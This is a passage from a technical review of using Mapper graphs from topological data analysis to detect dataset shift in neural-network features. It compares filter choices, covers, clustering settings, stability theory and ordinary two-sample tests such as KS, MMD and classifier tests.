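Predicted probabilities are comparable across datasets because they depend only on the input and the trained network. They expose shifts that change the predictions, so they help in judging harm. But if the network confidently classifies an unfamiliar group as pneumonia, that group falls in the same slice as the real cases, and only clustering can separate them. When a network is confident, most probabilities are also near 0 or 1, which leaves the middle slices almost empty. Using the raw scores instead spreads the inputs out. GTDA uses the predictions for all classes together, and Paluzo-Hidalgo extends the idea to hidden layers by treating each layer's computation as a Mapper-type construction.

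Class probabilities can also change sharply over a short distance, for example from 0.1 to 0.9 between two similar patients. The graph may then break at the model's decision boundary even though feature space has no gap there. Carrière and colleagues' guarantee for Mapper requires that the filter values of any two points within the linkage distance differ by less than the overlap between intervals. A principal component, an eccentricity or a distance to a measure, by contrast, never changes by more than the distance between the points.

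UMAP and t-SNE coordinates have no fixed formula, so values from separate runs are not comparable, and a joint map has the distortions already described. Clustering on the original distances can split points that the map wrongly put together, but it can't rejoin neighbours that the map put in distant slices. Madukpe and colleagues compared four filters on two concentric circles, using 15 intervals with 20% overlap. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all pairwise distances, kept the circular structure. The t-SNE graph was fragmented, and the UMAP graph broke into disconnected pieces. Madukpe and colleagues judged the graphs by eye on this one toy dataset, and they caution that the ranking may not hold in higher dimensions.

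### Density filters and sample size

A density filter measures how crowded a point's surroundings are, for example by averaging a Gaussian kernel of width h over the sample:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

A density filter can expose label shift, because a region becomes denser when it contains a larger share of the patients. It misses a shift that moves a whole neighbourhood of points together.

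Some density measures also change with the size of the sample. With ten patients at each position on the reference ring, every patient has 29 others within a distance of 0.6. With twenty at each position, every patient has 59, although the population is the same. Dividing these counts by the total number of other patients gives 0.24 and 0.25, which removes nearly all of the difference. The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour decreases as the sample grows, and doubling the sample shortens it by about 29% in two dimensions and 7% in ten.

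Even with the averaging in the formula above, the density estimate can depend on sample size, because the sum includes the point itself, which contributes 1/n. If the other points are far away compared with h, as they often are in high-dimensional feature spaces, this term can dominate, and halving the sample nearly doubles the estimated density. Leaving the point out of the sum fixes this. Many automatic rules also choose a smaller h for larger samples, so the analyst should set h once and use it for both populations.

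The simplest way to make the values comparable is to draw equal-sized samples from the two populations and use the same h. Measuring every point's density against one set-aside reference sample also works, but the filter then doesn't measure how densely the target patients are packed together, and label shift shows up only in the node counts.

Carrière and colleagues distinguish filters with exact values, such as a coordinate, from filters that the analyst must estimate from the data, such as PCA or density. When the filter is estimated, their bound on Mapper's expected error includes an extra term, the expected value of the largest filter error at any data point. For PCA this term shrinks as 1/√n, which does not slow Mapper's convergence if the data have an intrinsic dimension of at least two. They prove no such rate for density filters. Their results concern a single population, so a comparison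 of two populations must allow for errors in both filters.

### Using two or more filters

A second filter can reveal a difference that the clustering misses. Suppose patients fill a disc instead of a ring, and the target population has no patients near the top. With the horizontal coordinate alone, each slice is one cluster, and both populations give a simple chain of nodes. The missing patients only lower the target share of the middle nodes. Adding the vertical coordinate as a second filter divides the disc into boxes, and the boxes near the top contain no target patients.

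Making two separate graphs, one for each filter, would not always be enough. If the two features used as filters become correlated while the distribution of each stays the same, only their joint distribution changes.

The number of boxes grows with each added filter, a problem GTDA avoids. Suppose 1,000 patients are spread evenly over the range of every filter, and each filter has ten intervals with a gain of 0.3. Each interval then covers 13.7% of the range.

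| Filters | Boxes | Average patients per box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 137 |
| 2 | 100 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.35 |

Three filters already leave too few patients per box for useful clustering. Real data are spread less evenly, so some boxes stay well filled while many more are empty.

Using two filters also adds false loops, as in the muscle-signal graph. Where four boxes overlap at an inner corner of the grid, a single group of patients can produce four nodes joined by six edges, so β₁ = 3 although the data have no hole. Node shares are therefore safer than loop counts for comparing populations on such a graph.

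### A test of Mapper on three criteria

*A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms* compares ordinary Mapper with several variants on stability, cluster quality, and how well they preserve topology and shape. The variants include Ball Mapper, which uses no filter; F-mapper, which replaces sharp intervals with fuzzy ones; and Ensemble Mapper, which combines several graphs. The datasets were a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) with a hole cut in it, a noisy circle of 1,000 points, and 1,797 images of handwritten digits with 64 features each.

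For stability, the researchers changed Mapper's settings and also resampled the data. They measured cluster quality with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to others. For topology, they compared β₁ with its true value. Shape preservation meant following the geometry of the surface whatever the filter, and they used the number of edges per node to show how densely a graph covered it. These are the results for the Swiss roll:

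| Measure | Ordinary Mapper | F-mapper | Ball Mapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in β₁ across 50 resamples | 14.9% | 37.1% | 8.8% |
| Silhouette score | 0.018 | 0.020 | Not measured |
| Average β₁ across resolutions (true value 1) | 16.7 | 4.5 | About 455 |
| Average number of components (true value 1) | 2.3 | 20.6 | 1 |
| Edges per node, with 28 intervals for the filter-based methods | 1.2 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

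Ball Mapper's loop count has the lowest relative variation across the resamples, at 8.8%, but its overlapping balls consistently create hundreds of false loops. Relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a large mean lowers it. F-mapper averaged 3.6 loops, so its 37.1% is only about 1.3 loops. If Ball Mapper averaged around 455, its 8.8% would be about 40. F-mapper avoids many false loops, but it does so by breaking the surface into pieces.

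Ensemble Mapper kept the Swiss roll in one piece but gave it about 27 loops. It gave the noisy circle more than 40 loops, and ordinary Mapper did better there. On the digits, ordinary Mapper gave 12 components and one loop, while Ball Mapper gave one component and 11,054 loops. No method was best on all three criteria. For ordinary Mapper on the Swiss roll, the most stable setting preserved neither the topology nor the shape, so an analyst who chooses settings for stability alone could get a stable graph that misrepresents the data.

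The researchers also tried three filters on the Swiss roll. With ordinary Mapper, the silhouette scores were −0.049 for the second coordinate, −0.063 for the first principal component and −0.117 for the first coordinate. The researchers explain that the principal component puts distant parts of the spiral close together. More generally, they warn that an unsuitable filter can merge distinct regions, and that features not aligned with the filter may be missing from the graph or broken up. The scores don't show which filter is best, though, because a continuous sheet has no compact clusters, and the researchers treat the silhouette only as a diagnostic. They know of no theory for choosing a filter that is both stable and faithful to the topology.

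None of these experiments compared two populations or used features from a neural network. The variation between resamples is still relevant, because a real shift would be noticeable only if it changed β₁ by more than this variation.

### Learning a filter from the data

Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2024), in *Differentiable Mapper For Topological Optimization Of Data Representation*, present what they describe as the first method for optimising the filter itself. Ordinary Mapper is hard to optimise because a small change in the filter usually has no effect, until a point crosses the edge of an interval and the graph changes suddenly. They soften the edges. A point inside an interval always belongs to it, and a point just outside belongs with a probability that falls smoothly to zero. The method then repeats four steps:

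1. Compute the filter as a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = θ · x.
2. Draw ten random assignments of points to intervals and build a graph from each.
3. Score each graph by its total persistence, with lifetimes measured in filter values.
4. Adjust the weights θ to increase the average score.

The objective rewards a graph with more structure. In tests on three-dimensional shapes, the method recovered the directions the researchers had expected to be best, with absolute correlations above 0.998. For a table, the best direction ran along the legs, unlike either of the first two principal components.

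They also applied the method to 1,529 cells from human embryos, with 26,270 genes as features. The learned filter sorted the cells by age better than the starting filter did, even though the method had not used the ages. This was a weak comparison because the starting filter gave every gene the same weight. The learned filter also had about 17 times as many weights as there were cells, and the main experiments had no held-out sample, so the graph could contain structure specific to those cells.

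*Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation* (2025) reports no success with the method on a digits dataset when using the same kind of linear filter, but suggests that more flexible filters and finer tuning might help. *A Mapper Algorithm with implicit intervals and its optimization* (2024) instead learns the intervals for a fixed filter. Its objective rewards both intervals that fit the distribution of filter values and graphs with clear topology. The paper recommends several runs because the objective has many local optima, and leaves learning the filter and intervals together to future work.

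None of these objectives rewards a difference between two populations, so the filter that shows the most branches in the reference may not vary in the direction of the shift. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a more direct approach for persistent homology, in which training adjusts the order in which points and edges enter the complex so that the resulting diagrams predict a label. An analyst could train a Mapper filter similarly, with "reference" and "target" as the labels. A flexible enough filter would separate even two random halves of one population, so the analyst would need to test it on new patients.

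### Choosing a filter after seeing the result

Choosing a filter by eye carries the same risk. Oulhaj and colleagues describe a common practice in which analysts build graphs with many settings and keep the best one. Each extra filter raises the chance of a false alarm, as each extra check does in monthly monitoring. With 20 independent filters, each tested at the 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm in 64% of comparisons where there is no shift. The figure is lower when the filters resemble each other, but usually still above 5%.

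Belton and Schnider (2026), in *The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data*, study how far the choice of settings can determine the graph. They cite an earlier proof that any graph can be a Mapper graph if the filter returns three numbers. They then fix the filter as a simple projection of points in a plane and vary only the cover and clustering. Any tree can still result, provided there are at least as many points as nodes and the points are in general position.

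A stronger result has been proved for points on a convex curve such as the ring. The twelve reference points could produce the graph formed by the eight corners and twelve edges of a cube, which has five independent loops. In the proof, the clusters are chosen by hand, subject only to the rule that the lines joining their points must not cross. Ordinary single linkage allows far less freedom because it has only one threshold. Even so, an unusual graph is weak evidence if the analyst could have adjusted the settings until it appeared.

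Fixing one filter in advance avoids the problem and uses all the data for a single test, but that filter may be unable to detect the shift. If the analyst had chosen the distance from the centre, no number of patients would reveal the gap in the ring.

Requiring several filters to agree can miss a real shift. The horizontal coordinate shows the gap, but the distance from the centre and the distance to the nearest reference point do not, so a majority vote among the three would miss it. Filters can also agree merely because they measure nearly the same thing. A better method is to fix a short list of filters and test the largest standardised score across it, as with the dimensionality reduction settings. The test can then detect a shift that only one filter shows, though it loses some power.

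With a held-out sample, the analyst can explore freely on one part of the data, then fix the filter and the flagged region and test them once on the rest. The drawback is that the test uses fewer patients. If the two populations are the same size and 120 of the 200 patients in a region chosen in advance come from the target, an exact binomial test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006. With 60 of 100, the p-value is 0.057.

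A hospital that monitors its data every month can combine these approaches. It could fix three filters with different blind spots, such as a principal component fitted to the reference, the distance to a set-aside reference sample and the predicted probability of pneumonia. If another filter shows a notable difference, the next month's patients can serve as the held-out sample. If the difference doesn't reappear, the analyst can try a different filter but will need another group of new patients to test it.

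## Cover, clustering and sampling error

The graph depends on the cover as well as the filter. With the horizontal coordinate as the filter, four intervals and a gain of 0.4, the twelve points of the ring gave a closed loop. With three intervals and the same gain, each interval is 2/(3 − 0.8) = 0.909 long, and neighbouring intervals overlap only from −0.455 to −0.091 and from 0.091 to 0.455. The points have horizontal coordinates of 0, ±0.5, ±0.866 and ±1, so none of them lies in an overlap. Without shared points there are no edges, so the same data give four unconnected nodes instead of a loop.

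The table gives the results for one to five intervals, with the gain at 0.4 and the linkage distance δ at 0.6 throughout.

| Intervals | Reference: pieces | Reference: loops | Target: pieces | Target: loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Mapper finds the loop only with four intervals. With six or more, no interval contains both the point at 90° and the one at 120°, so the ring breaks there. With two, the left and right nodes share both the top point and the bottom point, but Mapper draws a single edge between them. A variant called MultiNerve Mapper draws one edge for each separate piece of the overlap, so it would find the loop in this case.

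### Resolution and gain

Carrière and colleagues call the interval length r the resolution. The gain g is, as before, the fraction of that length that two neighbouring intervals share. Other authors use "resolution" for the number of intervals, so a high resolution means a coarse cover under the first definition and a fine one under the second.

Long intervals merge features that lie close together along the filter. Shorter intervals can separate these features but leave fewer points in each slice, so the clusters depend more on chance. A larger gain puts more points in the overlaps and makes edges more reliable, but a gain above one half also creates false loops.

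The number of points in an overlap matters more than the gain. Suppose a group of patients forms a chain through ten intervals, with ten patients per interval on average and a gain of 0.4. Each overlap contains four patients on average, so under random sampling it is empty with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. At least one of the chain's nine overlaps is empty in 15% of samples. With half as many patients, that figure rises to 73%. Halving the gain instead has the same effect. A smaller target sample can therefore appear to have lost a connection that its population still has.

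### The clustering threshold

If δ is too small, groups split, and if it is too large, separate groups merge. Because DBSCAN discards isolated points, a sparse group can also disappear from the graph.

A threshold that suits the reference may be too small for a sparser target. The target may be sparser because it has fewer patients, or because its patients differ more from one another, as the unfamiliar images did in the experiments by Datta and colleagues. Only the greater variation among patients is a shift. Drawing equal-sized samples removes the effect of having fewer patients.

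Raising δ for the target alone is a poor fix. With only every second reference point, the ring breaks into six pieces at δ = 0.6. Raising δ to 1.1 leaves two pieces but still no loop, because the middle slices of the four-interval cover connect only through the missing points at 90° and 270°. Separate thresholds can also hide a real shift. If every distance in the target is 40% larger than in the reference and the analyst raises δ by 40% to match, the clusters stay the same and no longer show the extra spread.

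### Convergence to the Reeb graph

Carrière and colleagues ask how far a Mapper graph can lie from the Reeb graph of the underlying shape. They list the pieces, branches and loops of each graph with the range of filter values that each one spans, and compare the lists with the bottleneck distance. Their main theorem gives the bound

$$d\big(\text{Reeb graph},\ \text{Mapper graph}\big)\le r+2\,\omega(\delta)$$

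where ω(δ) limits how much the filter can change between two points at most δ apart. For a coordinate or a principal component, ω(δ) = δ. The bound holds under three conditions:

1. δ is at most a quarter of the shape's reach and of its convexity radius. The reach is the distance within which every point in space has a unique nearest point on the shape, and the convexity radius is the size up to which balls on the shape are convex.
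2. Any two sample points within δ of each other have filter values that differ by less than the overlap, gr.
3. Every point of the shape has a sample point within δ/4.

The ring example fails all three conditions. A unit circle has a reach of 1, so δ may be at most 0.25, but the example uses 0.6. Neighbouring points differ by up to 0.5 in the filter, while the overlap is only 0.286. Some points of the circle are also 0.26 from the nearest sample point, above the permitted 0.15. The loop at four intervals was therefore lucky. Meeting the first and third conditions together takes at least 51 evenly spaced points. With a gain of 0.4, the theorem guarantees the loop only once there are 57 points, because the bound must fall below 1, the smallest error that could delete the circle's loop.

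For random samples and a filter with ω(δ) proportional to δ, the expected distance shrinks at the rate

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/b}$$

where b is roughly the intrinsic dimension of the data. No other estimator can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm. Halving the error takes a little over four times as much data in two dimensions, and more than a thousand times as much in ten.

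### Choosing the settings by subsampling

The best settings depend on features of the distribution that an analyst doesn't know, so Carrière and colleagues estimate them from the data:

1. Draw a subsample of about n/(log n) points. For 1,000 patients, this is 145.
2. Set δ to the largest distance from any patient to the nearest one in the subsample. In their experiments, they averaged this over 100 subsamples.
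3. Find the largest difference V in filter value between two patients at most δ apart.
4. Choose a gain between one third and one half, and set r just above V/g.

In their experiments, they used a gain of 0.4 and a version of MultiNerve Mapper that needs only r > V, so their intervals could be 2.5 times shorter.

The rule replaces a search through many settings, but it is sensitive to outliers. Suppose one of the 1,000 patients lies at distance 5 from all the others. About six out of seven subsamples leave this patient out, and each gives a δ of at least 5. The average δ is then above 4, which could merge all the other patients into one cluster. Applying the rule separately at two hospitals would also give two different covers, so an analyst comparing them should derive the settings from set-aside reference data and use them for both populations.

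The theory assumes a smooth surface without sharp corners, but many networks set negative activations to zero, which can fold a smooth surface into one with corners, where the reach is zero. The theory also assumes that the probability of finding a patient within a small distance t of any point on the surface is at least proportional to tᵇ, so very rare groups can weaken the guarantee. The filter must change structure at only finitely many values, and an analyst needs a limit on how steep it is, which may be hard to obtain for a network's class probabilities. An analyst cannot check all these conditions from a sample of feature vectors, so the rule is a reasonable starting point for a network but has no guarantee.

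### Confidence regions for loops and branches

A loop that spans little of the filter's range may come from the cover. To check for this, Carrière and colleagues find a distance η such that, with a chosen confidence, the Mapper graph lies within η of the Reeb graph. They then draw a square of side 2η around each feature's point in the persistence diagram. If the square touches the diagonal, the feature may be an artefact.

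They obtain η in two ways. Deriving it from the theorem is valid for large samples but very conservative. On a Klein bottle, a closed surface, in four dimensions, the squares were still very large with 10 million points. They also draw new samples from the data with replacement, rebuild the graph each time and measure its distance from the original. This gives usable regions, but they leave open whether it is valid for Mapper.

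The two branches in a dataset of 145 people, some with diabetes and some without, passed the test at 85% confidence with 100 resamples. Mapper also found the expected loop in 72 photographs of a toy duck taken from different angles, but the loop failed the test because its square touched the diagonal.

In principle, these regions could be used to compare hospitals. Each hospital's graph would need to lie within its own η of its Reeb graph with 97.5% confidence. If the distance between the two graphs were then larger than the sum of the two η values, that would be evidence at the 5% level that the Reeb graphs differ. The test would have little power because the regions are so wide, and it would miss most label shifts, as would any comparison of shape alone.

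### Measuring instability

Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019), in *A Numerical Measure of the Instability of Mapper-Type Algorithms*, measure how much the clusters change from sample to sample, without assuming a smooth surface. They describe a Mapper result as a function f that gives each point the set of clusters it belongs to. The distance between two results f and g is the share of points whose sets differ, after matching the cluster names within each slice as well as possible:

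$$D_M(f,g)=\min_{\pi}\ \frac1n\,\#\{\,j : f(x_j)\ne \pi g(x_j)\,\}$$

Here π renames the clusters. The instability is the expected value of this distance for two independent samples of size n, and it lies between 0 and 1. To estimate it, the analyst divides the data into k equal parts, leaves out each part in turn, builds k graphs, and averages the distance over all pairs of graphs, using only the points that both contain. (The paper divides the sum by k(k + 1)/2, but k graphs form only k(k − 1)/2 pairs. With ten parts, its divisor would make the estimate 18% too low.)

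The shape can change even when instability is low. If the ring loses the point at 0°, node F splits in two and the loop opens. Two of the eleven remaining points change cluster, so the distance from the full ring is 0.18. If the ring loses the point at 90° instead, the loop also opens, but every remaining point keeps its clusters and the distance is 0. An analyst who plans to compare loop counts needs to measure how much those counts vary.

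The main theorem of Belchí and colleagues limits the instability for any distance γ ≥ 0:

$$\text{instability}\le 2\Big(P(T_\gamma)+P(D_\partial>\gamma)+P(\text{some slice is empty})\Big)$$

P(T_γ) is the probability that a point lies within γ of a boundary, either between clusters or at the edge of a slice. P(D_∂ > γ) is the probability that a sample's clustering differs from the ideal one by more than a boundary shift of γ. For example, if 5% of patients lie within γ of a boundary, 10% of samples have boundaries that move further than γ, and slices are never empty, the instability is at most 0.30. A larger γ raises the first probability and lowers the second, and a poor choice of γ can push the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative.

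The bound shows that instability can come from small samples, slices with few points, boundaries that cut through crowded regions, and clusterings nearly as good as the best one. The theorem assumes that a unique clustering minimises some objective function, as in K-means. Under further conditions, the instability tends to zero as the sample grows.

In one experiment, Belchí and colleagues used 5,000 noisy points from two concentric circles, with 17 intervals, an overlap of 35% and DBSCAN clustering. As they raised the clustering radius, the instability first fell because small pieces caused by noise disappeared. It then rose sharply each time the graph changed structure: when the inner circle lost detail just above a radius of 0.1, when it vanished at about 0.32, and when the two circles merged at about 0.45. They suggest choosing settings at a local minimum of the instability.

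The lowest instability overall is a poor guide to choosing settings, because a single interval gives the ring a one-node graph that would be very stable in large samples but would show nothing about the ring's shape. Belchí and colleagues note that complicated graphs are often less stable, and they recommend looking for settings where the graph gains structure while the instability hardly rises. Carrière and colleagues object that choosing a stable range of settings gives no statistical guarantee. In the three-axis evaluation, the most stable setting for the Swiss roll misrepresented its shape.

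### Covers that adapt to the data

Equal intervals can leave some slices crowded and others almost empty. D-Mapper, which Tao and Ge (2024) introduce in *A distribution-guided Mapper algorithm*, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the filter values and uses one interval per component. Each interval runs from the α/2 quantile of its component to the 1 − α/2 quantile, so a smaller α gives more overlap.

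They compared it with ordinary Mapper on three simulated shapes. They measured cluster quality with the silhouette score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the share of features that passed a resampling test for noise like the one above.

| Shape | Clusters, ordinary Mapper | Clusters, D-Mapper | Share of features kept, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate circles | 0.640 | 0.716 | 100% |
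| Two crossing circles | 0.574 | 0.640 | 100% |
| Three-dimensional cat | 0.480 | 0.510 | 100% |

D-Mapper gave tighter clusters but no higher topological score. Tao and Ge tuned both methods over 50 values to maximise the average of these two measures, so the results don't show how either would perform with settings chosen in advance. The quantile rule is also a drawback for a shift test, because the graph could omit points at the ends of the range, where unusual patients are likely to be. On the separate circles, α was 0.127, which leaves about 6% of the lowest fitted component below the first interval.

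A cover based only on filter values cannot help when a crowded group and a sparse one have the same values. Ruscitti and McInnes (2024), in *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density*, met this problem when they tracked research topics over time. Computer science produces far more papers per month than number theory, so a time interval that suits one is too short or too long for the other. They let the width of each slice vary from point to point. With their Gaussian formula, a point x belongs to the slice with midpoint m when

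$$|f(x)-m|<h\sqrt{\Sigma(x)},\qquad \Sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta(x)-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

Here h is half the length of the original interval, and β(x) measures how widely the filter values of x's nearest neighbours are spaced, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Points in sparse regions have a large β and so belong to wider slices. The paper states that the slices always cover the data, but Σ is below 1, so points in crowded regions can fall between two slices. An analyst should count the points that belong to no slice.

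Ruscitti and McInnes prove a bound of the same form as before, r + 2ω(δ), but r is now the range of filter values in the widest slice. Widening slices for sparse groups therefore also loosens the bound. They report that the method makes the graph less sensitive to the settings. Their comparison with ordinary Mapper is qualitative and uses a synthetic dataset with a dense loop and a separate sparse group.

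Neither study compared two populations. If an analyst fits an adaptive cover separately to each hospital, a group that is sparser in the target hospital gets wider slices there, which can hide the difference. Fitting the cover once, on held-out reference data, avoids this.

### What must stay the same

Two graphs are comparable only if they use the same interval endpoints, clustering rule and threshold, and come from samples of equal size. Using the same number of intervals is not enough. Suppose a second sample contains the whole reference ring and one extra patient at a horizontal coordinate of 1.5, half a unit to the right of the ring. If the software stretches four intervals over the new range, each is 0.893 long and none contains both the point at 90° and the point at 120°. The ring then breaks into four pieces, whereas the original endpoints keep the loop intact.

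Papers also define overlap in different ways. In the formula that Ruscitti and McInnes give for evenly spaced intervals, an overlap parameter of 0.5 means that neighbouring intervals share 20% of their length, which is a gain of 0.2.

Even when the reference and target samples are the same size and are analyzed with the same settings, the difference between them needs to be compared with the variation among reference samples. In McCabe's Fashion-MNIST experiment, an unstable loop made that variation large.

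### A sweep over the settings

A single cover can miss a difference or create one, so an analyst should report results for a range of settings:

1. Before examining the target, choose a grid. Five numbers of intervals, three gains and four linkage distances give 60 settings. Use set-aside reference data to fix the endpoints and to remove settings that give a single node or almost nothing but isolated ones.
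2. Divide the other held-out reference patients into 99 separate groups of the target's size, as in the test for a graph distance.
3. For every setting, build a graph for the target and for each reference group, and compute the same score for all 100, such as the distance from a central graph built on the set-aside data.
4. Count a difference at a setting if the target's score is among the five largest.
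5. Report the share of settings in which a difference appears, and show where they lie on the grid.

This share depends on which settings the analyst included and need not change with the amount of evidence, so it should not be read as a p-value. In the table for the ring, the reference and target differ in pieces or loops at three of the five settings, or 60%. With ten patients at each position instead of one, the graphs have the same shape and the share is still 60%. Permutation tests, however, found no evidence of a shift in the smaller sample and strong evidence in the larger one.

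The settings also reuse the same patients, so their results are correlated. Without a shift, each setting shows a difference about 5% of the time. If the 60 settings were independent, 12 or more would show a difference about four times in 100,000. If the settings always agreed, all 60 would show a difference together about 5% of the time. Real grids fall between these cases, and the analyst cannot tell where from the share of settings at which the target differs alone.

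The reference groups provide the missing baseline. The analyst treats each of the 99 groups in turn as if it were the target and calculates the share of settings at which its score is among the five largest of the 100. If the target's share is 40% and 12 reference groups have a share at least that large, the p-value is 13/100. If only one does, it is 2/100. With 500 patients in each group, this requires 49,500 reference patients and 6,000 graphs, in addition to the set-aside data. A smaller hospital could use the minimum of 19 groups and count a difference only when the target has the largest score.

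## Topological scores against ordinary two-sample tests

A topological detector is worth using if it finds shifts that an ordinary two-sample test misses, given the same feature vectors, sample size and false-positive rate. It may also be worth using if it has equal power but gives the analyst more information about the shift. Either claim requires comparison with a well-chosen ordinary test, because a poor setting can make such a test look much weaker than it is.

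### The 2019 benchmark

Topological scores are usually compared with a two-sample test from the benchmark of Rabanser and colleagues, published in final form in 2019. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, by making small changes meant to fool a classifier, and by removing images of one class. Most of the shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. They ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 target images.

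They either kept the raw pixels or reduced each image to a shorter vector. Some reductions used PCA, random projections or an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it) to produce 32 numbers. Another used the ten class probabilities from a ResNet-18 classifier. They then applied either MMD to the whole vector or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to each coordinate, with a Bonferroni correction. They also trained a classifier to tell the two populations apart. The table gives the share of shifts that some of these combinations detected.

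| Input | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | Not run |
| Raw pixels | Classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on class probabilities did best overall, but they often missed small changes. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the tests detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. They also often missed label shift created by removing images of one class, detecting 7% of these shifts with 100 images and 40% with 1,000.

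The benchmark is an imperfect standard for topological methods because its MMD test used only the median bandwidth, and none of its dimensionality reductions used the classifier's last hidden layer, which is the usual input for a topological score.

### Classifier-based tests

A classifier two-sample test splits each population in half, trains a classifier on one half of each to predict which population a vector came from, and counts its correct answers on the rest. If the populations have the same distribution and equal numbers of held-out vectors, the classifier can only guess, and the number correct out of N is approximately

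$$K\sim\text{Binomial}\left(N,\tfrac12\right)$$

With 200 held-out vectors, the one-sided test indicates a shift at the 5% level if the classifier labels at least 113 correctly. On the ring, the best possible classifier labels points from the top as reference and all others as target. With equal numbers of reference and target points, it labels every target point correctly but only a quarter of the reference points, so it would average 125 correct labels out of 200.

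The main drawback of a classifier test is that half the data goes into training. In the 2019 benchmark, the classifier detected only 1% of shifts with ten images. That classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on raw images, though, and a logistic regression on existing features has far fewer weights to learn. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) lists the logistic regression version and describes classifier tests as widely used for high-dimensional data. A topological detector should therefore be compared with a logistic regression on the same features as well as with MMD.

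### Later evidence on ordinary tests

Recent studies still mostly use the same family of tests. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), for instance, evaluates KS, MMD, the Cramér–von Mises test (which adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions, whereas KS takes the largest gap) and a test based on the difference between two densities.

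Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, 2026) repeated part of the 2019 benchmark. Their detection rates for two KS methods and MMD differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They also tested data streams in which the relation between the features and the class changed while the distribution of the features stayed the same. The tests received the class as an extra column. MMD detected the change in all five families of streams, but column-by-column KS missed it in two of them, because it cannot detect a change that affects only how columns vary together. Most changes of shape involve several coordinates at once, so KS alone would be too weak a baseline for topological scores.

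They then used a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, adding an artificial label and changing it in some parts of the table. With default thresholds, KS, KS on random projections and ordinary MMD flagged 98–100% of the windows they had not altered. For KS, the main cause was columns that behave like identifiers. These columns differed even without an inserted change because the reference and the windows came from different positions in the data. A valid permutation test would also detect this difference, because the samples have different distributions.

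A faster version of MMD did better. It converts each row into 200 random cosine features and compares their averages, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. The researchers set its threshold just above the 99th percentile of its values in 29 unchanged windows. It detected 80.4% of windows with a strong change, at a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but failed when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of labels. The false-positive rate is somewhat optimistic because it includes the windows used to set the threshold. The choice of baseline still mattered more than the choice between the two forms of MMD, and a topological score would also depend on the baseline.

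### Persistence diagrams and energy distance

Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*, made one of the few direct comparisons on network features. One of their scores was the energy distance, a form of MMD without a bandwidth:

$$E^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert$$

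Here x and x′ come from the reference, and y and y′ from the target. A local version replaces the distances between populations with each point's distances to its five nearest neighbours in the other sample. The third score was a transport distance between the persistence diagrams of the two samples.

For each test, they drew 15 pairs of subsamples from the reference and 15 pairs with one subsample from each population. Each subsample had 1,000 vectors. They then used a t-test to check whether the distances between populations differed from those within the reference. They repeated the procedure 20 times, and the table shows how many runs detected a shift.

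| Comparison | Model performance | Local energy | Energy | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST training images with themselves | 0.994, 0.994 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST training and test images | 0.994, 0.984 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| MNIST with different class proportions | 0.998, 0.909 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Satellite images, training and test from the same domain | 0.908, 0.867 | 11 | 4 | 18 |
| Lymph node images from different domains | 0.965, 0.481 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

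All three scores detected the large shifts every time, so those rows don't show which is most powerful. In the two comparisons with a small drop in performance, persistence flagged a shift much more often than energy distance. On the MNIST training and test images, local energy did as well as persistence and took about one second per run instead of about 29. Persistence's advantage may therefore come from its emphasis on close neighbours rather than from topology.

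The extra detections may also not be useful. The reference was training data rather than held-out data, which can create a difference even without a shift. For MNIST, Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that the digit 6 is drawn slightly differently in the official training and test sets. Persistence could have detected either difference.

The experiment doesn't establish a false-positive rate, because the no-shift rows compare a dataset with itself instead of with a new sample from the same population. The t-test also treats repeated subsamples as independent evidence, so drawing more of them can lower the p-value without adding any data. In one satellite comparison, every distance within the reference was zero, so any other dataset would have looked shifted. This presumably happened because the reference was no larger than a single subsample.

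### Persistence, kurtosis and MMD on text

Kaleche compared the methods at fixed false-positive rates, using the same alteration as in the earlier test of PCA dimensions. It makes text embeddings less varied but keeps their mean and covariance, so a detector that monitored only the mean and covariance would miss it. Each window held 200 embeddings, reduced to nine dimensions.

One of the competing scores was Mardia's kurtosis:

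$$b=\mathbb{E}\left[\left((x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)^2\right]$$

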